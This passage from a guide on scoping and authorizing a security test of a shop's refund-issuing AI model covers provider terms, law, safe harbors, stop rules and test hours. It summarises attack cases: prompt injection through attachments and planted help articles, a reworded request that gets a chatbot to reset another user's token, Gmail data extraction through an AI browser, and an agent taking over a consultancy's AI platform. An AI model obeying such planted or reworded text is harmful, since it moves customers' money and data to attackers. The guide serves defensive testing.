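OpenAI also lets developers attach a safety identifier to each request, a code that represents one end user without naming them. Giving each tester a separate identifier lets OpenAI trace a flagged prompt to the test. Testers must not use real customers' identifiers, because OpenAI could block them and can't currently unblock an individual identifier. OpenAI currently describes such blocks for suspicious biological or chemical requests, which a refund test doesn't need.

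A test account must not look like an attempt to hide, so the shop should open it in its own name and tell the provider what it is for. Anthropic forbids users to create multiple accounts to avoid detection or to use a different account to get around a ban. If the provider suspends the test account, the testers can't just continue with the live key.

The shop also should not give its provider key to the testing firm. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement bars customers from transferring API keys to a third party or sharing login credentials between users. The shop can host the test copy itself, keep the key on that server and give the testers access to the application. The testers can still read the source code and configuration if the shop removes the key first.

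Special access to a model can distort the test results. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets approved users work with adjusted safeguards, which helps testers whose own tools run on Claude. But if the test copy of the assistant also ran with those safeguards, attacks could succeed against it that would fail against the live assistant. On Google's cloud, enabling the program for certain Claude models also means that Google logs every prompt and response for those models.

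### Computer misuse law

A breach of contract isn't necessarily a crime. The main US statute on computer crime, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who access a computer without authorization or exceed their authorized access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their access when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted access for an improper purpose. The ruling makes it harder to prosecute someone just for breaking terms of use, but the Court left open whether a contract can put part of a computer off limits.

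Since 2022, US Justice Department policy has directed federal prosecutors to decline charges over good-faith security research, but it doesn't prevent a company from suing. In the UK, the test under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 is whether the person had consent from someone entitled to control access to the program or data. The shop can give that consent for its own account records, but not for the delivery-tracking company's server.

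The testers' legal risk is therefore greatest when a test goes beyond the shop's systems or involves a real person's data. The shop and the testing firm may be in different countries, so their lawyers should check the law in both, and in any country where the servers are.

### Safe harbors

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) argues that AI companies' terms and enforcement discourage good-faith research because researchers fear lawsuits and account bans. It proposes that companies commit to two safe harbors. A legal safe harbor would protect researchers from legal action if they followed the rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. A technical safe harbor would protect their accounts through either advance approval by a trusted outside body or a transparent appeals process. Researchers would need both because an account ban can end a project even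 without a lawsuit.

Companies now offer parts of this, though some measures may predate the proposal. Microsoft's bounty programme, which pays people for reporting flaws, gives good-faith testers a legal safe harbor, but Microsoft reserves the right to interrupt any attack, including a valid test. OpenAI accepts appeals against enforcement decisions and may grant specific partners exceptions to its policies. OpenRouter's approval process comes nearest to a technical safe harbor, since OpenRouter coordinates with the providers to keep the customer's account from being flagged. But OpenRouter grants approval at its own discretion, whereas Longpre and colleagues wanted people outside the company to have a say. None of the terms compared here guarantees that a good-faith tester's account will stay open.

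The proposal was mainly about independent researchers who examine a company's model uninvited. The shop is better placed because it is a paying customer asking to test its own product, and the provider has a commercial reason to answer. A small shop may still wait a long time for a reply from a very large provider.

### Permissions for the shop assistant's test

The shop needs fewer permissions if it replaces outside services with mock versions. Which permissions it still needs depends on which companies' systems the test will reach.

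| Party | What the testers need before they start |
|---|---|
| The shop | A signed authorization that names the testers, systems, methods, dates and an emergency contact |
| Model provider | Written authorization for prompt injection through the shop's own application, from a named test account |
| Cloud company | Usually no approval for the shop's own resources; a check that its rules cover each service, with the shop's authorization ready to show |
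| Intermediary such as OpenRouter, if the shop uses one | Approval for the models and techniques, requested at least a week ahead |
| Payment and mail services | Nothing if the test copy uses mock versions; otherwise written permission or the service's official test mode |
| Delivery-tracking company | Nothing if the testers connect their own server; otherwise written permission |
| Provider of any model that the testers use to write attacks | A check that its terms allow this, and special access if its safeguards block the work |
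| Owners of the accounts and mailboxes in the test | Their agreement, or invented accounts and mailboxes that the testers control |

OpenRouter asks for a description of the use case, the models and providers, the types of technique, and the timeline. These details would also work well in a request to any other provider. The shop should add the test account's identifier, a contact who will answer during the test, and a statement that the testers won't seek content the provider prohibits. If they want to test for such content, they should request permission separately, since the permissive reading doesn't cover it.

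Some tests are forbidden even with the shop's signed permission. Microsoft forbids denial-of-service testing on its cloud, so testers couldn't attack an application hosted there with the flood of messages identified in the system map. They could measure how the application handles a surge of ordinary traffic, or hire a Microsoft-approved firm to simulate the attack. Microsoft also forbids using its services for phishing, which is another reason to send every test email to a mailbox the testers control.

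The rules of engagement should also say when testers must stop:

- **They see a real person's data.** They tell the shop and delete their copy. If the data came from Microsoft's services, its rules also require them to notify Microsoft and mention the access in their report.
- **A test moves real money or emails an outsider.** The shop disconnects the tool and tries to reverse the effect.
- **They reach the systems of the provider, the cloud company or another supplier.** They stop at the first proof and report it to that company.
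- **They find a working password or key that belongs to someone else.** They record where it was and don't try it.
- **The provider sends a warning or restricts the account.** They don't switch to another account, and the shop replies with the authorization.
- **The model begins to produce content that the provider prohibits.** They end that line of attack, even if it might have led to a refund.
- **The live assistant slows down or fails.** They pause until the shop knows whether the test is the cause.
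- **The shop changes its model, provider or cloud service.** They check that the permissions still apply.

After any of these, the testers resume only when the shop's named contact agrees in writing. If the problem involved another company's systems, they also need that company's agreement.

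## Setting scope and effort: what testing firms report

Even with every permission it needs, the shop has far more to test than it can pay for, because any text that reaches the model could influence any tool. A scope document records how the testers will use their limited time. It lists the harms they will look for, the parts they will attack, the attacker roles they will play, the environment and data they will use, when they will stop, and what nobody will test.

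Most published advice on scoping AI security assessments comes from firms that sell them. It is a good guide to how practitioners work, but weak evidence about which methods find more flaws.

### From harms to test cases

Schellman's *Considerations When Including AI Implementations in Penetration Testing* (2024) advises owners to ask "What's the worst that could happen" in their particular application, and then to work with the testers to simulate it. Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own products, similarly recommends choosing the possible impacts first and working backward to the ways someone could cause them, in its account of testing 100 generative AI products (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025).

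For the shop, one impact is a refund to a stranger. Traced backward, this requires the payment code to accept the stranger's account, the model to request the refund, some text to prompt that request, and someone to write the text. Each step adds an entry to the scope: the refund function, the model with its system prompt, ticket attachments, and the role of a customer with a new account.

Microsoft's team applies this to whole systems. According to SC Media, its report covers 80 operations since 2021, and only 24% of the products were models. Apps and features made up 45%, plugins 16% and copilots 15%. The team describes each finding by the system, the actor, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. The actor may be a user who means no harm. If the shop adds an honest customer to its list of roles, the testers will also look for invented refund policies. The advice is based on one company's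 experience with its own products, and the team did not compare its approach with one that starts from a list of attacks.

*How We Test AI* (Damiris, 2026) describes how the testing firm Anvil Secure turns a threat model into a plan. The testers record the system's purpose, the model version, the components, the trust boundaries, the sensitive data and the agent's permissions, then list the possible attacks to produce the inventory of test cases for the whole engagement. Anvil tests the customer's model configuration and software but not the cloud infrastructure that the provider manages. The shop should ask whether testing would cover its own cloud settings, because they help determine who can copy the service credential.

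The document also needs to define what counts as passing. Kroll tested an AI telephone support agent that verified callers by asking about their past transactions and could then reset their passwords. The agent therefore had access to those transactions, and a successful injection might have exposed them. The client accepted this design because its human agents had used the same procedure for years. Another company might have called it a serious flaw, so testers can't decide whether a system passes without knowing how much risk its owner will accept.

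### Architecture-led and threat-led tests

LevelBlue's *Two Approaches for Offensive Testing of AI Systems* distinguishes two services that customers may confuse. An architecture-led test starts from the design. The testers apply STRIDE to the components, test each one against the threats identified, and report findings that engineers can trace to a particular component. A threat-led exercise starts from an attacker with a goal, such as stealing customer records. The testers chain several weaknesses together to reach the goal, and the owner learns whether its staff noticed the attack.

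The type of test affects what the owner has to prepare. For an architecture-led test, LevelBlue asks for diagrams, prompts, tool definitions, test accounts and access to a staging system (a copy used for testing). For a threat-led exercise, it also asks for a budget for queries, procedures for undoing damage, emergency contacts and agreed limits on what the agent may do. Security staff may take part as defenders.

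LevelBlue sells both services and often recommends buying them in sequence, starting with the architecture-led one. Although LevelBlue has a commercial interest in selling both, the order makes sense for the shop. If the payment code lacks a destination check, an architecture-led assessment could find the flaw at a lower cost than a week spent simulating a determined fraudster. A threat-led exercise would be more useful later, to test whether anyone notices a run of odd refunds.

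### OWASP's four layers

OWASP recommends that a penetration test of an agent cover four layers. Checking a scope document against these layers makes it easy to spot any that have no test cases.

| Layer | What testers try | A test for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Planted instructions, a changed goal | Does an attachment change which tool the model requests? |
| Tool execution | Unauthorized calls, altered arguments | Does the payment code accept a scripted refund to a stranger? |
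| Infrastructure | Exposed keys, weak gateway controls, tampering with logs | Can the assistant suppress the record of a refund? |
| Communication between agents | Altered messages, false identities | None, because the shop has one agent |

OWASP has a separate list of tests for applications that retrieve documents, covering the stages from ingestion and indexing through retrieval and prompt assembly to the model's answer. In one test that suits the shop's help articles well, the testers delete or correct an article, then check whether the old text still reaches the model from the index or a cache.

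OWASP also wants testers to confirm that each control works under normal conditions before they attack it. If the shop's refund limit was never switched on, an attack that exceeds it reveals a configuration error rather than a bypass.

Before testing starts, the parties should agree on minimum coverage, meaning which layers the testers will examine, how deeply, and with how many attacks. OWASP treats any gap in that coverage as a finding. The report then lists an entry such as "attachments: not tested" beside the flaws, so a manager has to accept the risk or pay for more work. Without that entry, a reader might assume attachments are safe because the report doesn't mention them.

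The rule is limited because testers can report only the gaps they know about. In Bahmad's example of the support bot, nobody had named the retrieval path, so nobody could have listed it as untested. The shop's table of inputs helps because testers can go through it and mark each source as tested or untested.

### Narrow and broad scopes

Published cases give some idea of what a narrow scope can miss.

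| Scope | What it would have missed |
|---|---|
| Chat messages and final answers | The planted document in Bahmad's support bot |
| The model and its prompts | An outdated component in one of Microsoft's products, and an SQL injection at McKinsey |
| Ordinary web flaws | Prompt injections that took private data from Gmail |
| The owner's systems, without its suppliers | The theft of customers' tokens from Drift's cloud |

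In the Microsoft case, described by Bullwinkel and colleagues, the outdated component allowed server-side request forgery, a familiar software flaw in which an attacker makes a server send requests on their behalf. In the larger McKinsey case, the actuarial consultancy Milliman reports that an autonomous AI agent took over McKinsey's internal AI platform in under two hours in February 2026, exposing 46.5 million chat messages and 95 system prompts. Testers who only typed into the chat window would probably have missed the route the agent used.

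Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes a test of Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, before its launch. Guided by a threat model, the testers demonstrated four prompt injection techniques that extracted users' private email from Gmail through the browser's assistant. A conventional web test might not have included any of these techniques.

To show what a fuller scope would have achieved, Bahmad replays the attack with checks on the user's message, the retrieved text and the answer. In the replay, a scan of the answer catches the leaked identifiers as a last resort. But the team in the original story already scanned answers for personal information and still missed the leak. Including a component in the scope gets someone to test it, but the test still has to be good enough.

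These cases may also make broad scopes look better than they are. After an incident, it is much easier to identify a part that nobody tested than to tell that a team missed the flaw because it tested everything in scope too thinly.

Suppose the shop has ten possible routes for an injection, one of which has a flaw that shows up in 1% of attempts, and the testers have time for 300 attempts. If they use all 300 on the flawed route, their chance of finding the flaw is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If they spread the attempts evenly, that route gets 30, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. Concentrating on one route is better only if the testers think it has more than about a 27% chance (0.26/0.95) of being the flawed one. With no information, that chance is 10%, so they should spread out. A threat model is worth making if it gives them a good reason to concentrate.

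Scripted tool calls escape most of this trade-off because each check needs so few attempts, so the testers can afford to cover every tool.

### Test copies and live systems

A test against live tools can cause the damage it is meant to prevent, such as paying a real refund to a stranger. SecureLayer7 says in *AI and LLM penetration testing* that its tests are safe for production by default, and that it runs destructive prompts on a staging system unless the client approves otherwise. Safe and destructive tests are harder to tell apart for an agent than for an ordinary website, because a harmless-looking question may lead the model to call a tool that changes something.

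A test copy avoids the damage but may behave differently. OWASP advises using the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as in production. Snyk, a software security company, requires its customers to provide a stable and representative test environment. Some differences are easy to overlook:

- **A small document index.** If the copy holds ten help articles and the live system holds thousands, a planted article will come up far more often in the copy. OWASP recommends also testing documents that are unlikely to rank first.
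- **Mock services.** A mock payment service may accept a refund that the real one would reject, or the reverse.
- **Missing people.** Nobody watches alerts on a test copy, so the test can't show whether staff would notice an attack.

The shop can run nearly all the tests on the copy and finish with a short check on the live assistant. The testers buy a cheap item with one account they control and try to get the refund sent to another. For the hour this takes, the shop lowers the refund limit to $5 and has someone ready to switch the tool off. The testers use only their own mailboxes, and afterward the shop deletes their tickets and attachments. It also has to remove any planted text that got into an index or a cache, or a customer may encounter it later.

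Schellman encourages testers to demonstrate the full impact of a finding within the agreed scope. On a test copy, two made-up customer accounts are enough for this. Using one account to read a single record belonging to the other proves the fault as well as reading all 40,000 records would.

### Estimating the hours

Testing firms often price a test by counting the application's parts. Cobalt, which sells penetration tests by subscription, sizes a web application by its user roles and interactive pages, and an API by its roles and endpoints (the addresses that accept requests). The shop assistant would look tiny by this measure, with one role and one chat window, even though its service credential gives access to every customer's account.

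*LLMs in Applications*, a post from the security consultancy Include Security, bases its estimate of testing effort on what the model can access. Its example is a support chatbot that answers questions from public documents and can reset a user's security token. The documents add little to test, because an attacker could read them anyway. The reset function deserves much more time, because the only rule against resetting someone else's token is in the system prompt. The model refuses a direct request for another user's token, but when the request is reworded, it treats the attacker as the token's owner, resets the token and reveals the new one.

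Include Security concludes that a model with little access needs fewer hours of testing and one with far-reaching access needs more, but its post gives no figures for either case. The firm warns that too few hours leave cases untested, and that testers eventually find very little in extra hours.

Other firms ask for similar facts. HackerOne, for example, which organizes tests by outside researchers, asks for the number and type of agents, how behaviour differs between user roles, which filters and model the application uses, and its rate limits. Rate limits matter because testers can lose testing time waiting for a slow application.

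Cobalt offers three levels of AI test. The lowest covers only prompt injection, the middle covers a model without external data, and the highest adds retrieval. Cobalt's *AI/LLM Methodologies* lists attacks planted in retrievable documents and checks on who may retrieve which content only at the highest level. The shop would need that level because of its help articles. But the levels depend on where the application gets its data, not on what its tools can do, so the shop would have to raise the refund tool separately when it agrees on the hours.

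Snyk is unusual in publishing a timetable. For a single agent or a small group of agents, it lists half a day for the kickoff, half a day for design review and planning, 4 or 9 days for testing, half a day for presenting the results, and a day for the retest, for a total of 6.5 or 11.5 days. The other work takes 2.5 days either way, so testing takes up 62% of the shorter engagement and 78% of the longer one. One person working eight-hour days would spend 32 or 72 hours on testing.

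The shop can check whether such a package is enough by estimating from its own test cases. If *F* is the fixed time for planning and reporting, *b*ᵢ the time to prepare the tests for component *i*, *n*ᵢ the number of attempts, and *t*ᵢ the tester's time per attempt, then the total is

*H* = *F* + Σ(*b*ᵢ + *n*ᵢ*t*ᵢ).

For attachments, the testers might need 9 hours to prepare files and automate their submission, then a minute to review each of 300 results, for a total of 14 hours. For the refund function, they might spend 10 hours reading the payment code and 4 minutes on each of 30 scripted calls, for a total of 12 hours. These inputs are guesses, but the firm and the shop can debate each one, which they couldn't do with a single figure for the whole test.

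### What the engagement data show

The largest set of results comes from Cobalt. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) analyses more than 16,500 Cobalt penetration tests of all kinds at nearly 3,000 organizations. In tests of AI applications, 32% of findings were high risk, compared with 12% across all tests. Organizations had fixed 38% of the high-risk AI findings. This was the lowest share for any type of test, but up from 21% a year earlier.

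The 32% is a share of findings, so it doesn't show how likely a test is to find something serious. An application whose only finding was rated high would have a share of 100%. Neither the report's headline figures nor Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* relates findings to the hours spent, so an owner can't use them to judge whether a nine-day test would find much more than a four-day one.

In the *Pulse* post, prompt injection accounts for 37.6% of the AI findings, insecure handling of the model's output for 10.2%, disclosure of sensitive information for 6.2%, and excessive agency (giving a model more power than it needs) for 4%. These shares partly reflect what customers bought. Cobalt's lowest level tests only for prompt injection, so a company that pays for it is unlikely to receive a report about excessive agency. The shop shouldn't cut the hours for its refund tool because such findings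 are rare in someone else's data.

Cobalt's explanations for the low repair rate only partly agree. Its chief technology officer, Gunter Ollmann, told SecurityBrief that the cause is largely flaws in the models, which customers often can't fix. The *Pulse* post also mentions changes to the application's architecture, which customers can make. The way testers write up a finding may affect which explanation seems right. "The model follows planted instructions" leaves the shop waiting for its provider, while "the payment code doesn't compare account numbers" gives a developer something to do that afternoon. (The post also says two high-risk flaws remain for each one fixed, but a repair rate of 38.4% leaves 1.6.)

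Testing firms have a commercial interest in the figures they publish. Cobalt reports in its post that 78% of security teams had seen automated scanners miss critical flaws, and it recommends tests led by people, which it sells. Kroll says it completed more than 100 assessments with generative AI components in 2025 and frequently found prompt injection, but it doesn't say in how many. Firms seldom publish engagements that found nothing, or cases where an attacker later got in through a part the testers had judged secure.

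Clients usually keep the details private too. Salesforce's *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary*, an attestation for one of its AI sales products, describes the tests and their scope but leaves out the findings. A buyer can at least learn from such a document whether the testers examined the tools and the retrieved data. Other developers can learn much more from published findings, such as those from Trail of Bits' test of Comet, but the firm and its client both had to be willing to disclose that particular test.

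Academic researchers have been harsher about red-teaming. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer et al., 2024) surveyed industry cases and research and found no settled meaning for the term. It warns that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", and it offers a bank of questions to make future exercises more specific. A written scope answers part of that criticism because it shows readers what the testing covered.

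### The shop assistant's scope

In *AI pentest scoping playbook*, a personal guide, the practitioner Devansh expects a scope document to run 10 to 20 pages and thinks a shorter one must be missing something. The shop can keep the agreement itself to a page that its managers will read, and attach its system map, input table, tool list and permissions.

| Part | What the shop and the testers agree |
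|---|---|
| Decision to inform | Whether the assistant may keep paying refunds without staff approval |
| Harms | A refund to the wrong account or above the order's price; one customer's data reaching another person; email to outsiders in the shop's name; a refund or promise that the policy doesn't allow |
| In scope | The chat window, tickets and attachments, help-article index, code that builds the context window, three tools, tracking connection, service credential, the shop's cloud settings and logs |
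| Out of scope | The model's weights, the suppliers' own systems, deception of staff, floods of messages |
| Attacker roles | A stranger with a new account, a past customer, the author of an attached document, a member of staff who edits help articles, a thief with the service credential, and an honest customer |
| Environment | A test copy with the live model version, filters and settings; mock payment and mail; a tracking server run by the testers; one supervised hour on the live assistant |
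| Test data | Invented customers, orders and tickets; the full set of help articles |
| Access | White-box for the application, black-box for the model |
| Passing | No scripted call breaks a payment or account rule; for injections, the testers report how often each attack worked |
| Stopping | The agreed rules of engagement, plus a limit of 300 attempts on any one route unless both sides extend it |
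| Untested | Biased refusals, languages other than English, the real payment service beyond the live check, any later model version |

The hours below are illustrative. They fill Snyk's two testing periods, assuming one tester, but the division between components is invented for the shop.

| Component | Nine days (illustrative hours) | Four days (illustrative hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Attachments and ticket text | 14 | 8 |
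| Refund tool and payment checks | 12 | 8 |
| Account lookup and service credential | 10 | 6 |
| Context-building code, packages, cloud settings and logs | 10 | 4 |
| Chat window, including long conversations and persuasive letters | 8 | 3 |
| Email tool | 6 | 3 |
| Help articles and their index | 6 | 0 |
| Delivery-tracking connection | 6 | 0 |
| **Total testing** | **72** | **32** |

Planning, the presentation and the retest would add 20 hours to either version. Attachments and refunds get the most time because a stranger can write an attachment and the refund tool pays out money. Help articles get less, since only staff can edit them.

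If the shop buys four days, help articles and the tracking connection move to the untested list, each with a reason and the name of the manager who accepted the risk. The entry for attachments must also reflect the smaller effort. After the test, it might read, "120 attempts with PDF files in English; no photographs." A manager who knows how often customers photograph broken goods may decide to pay for another day.
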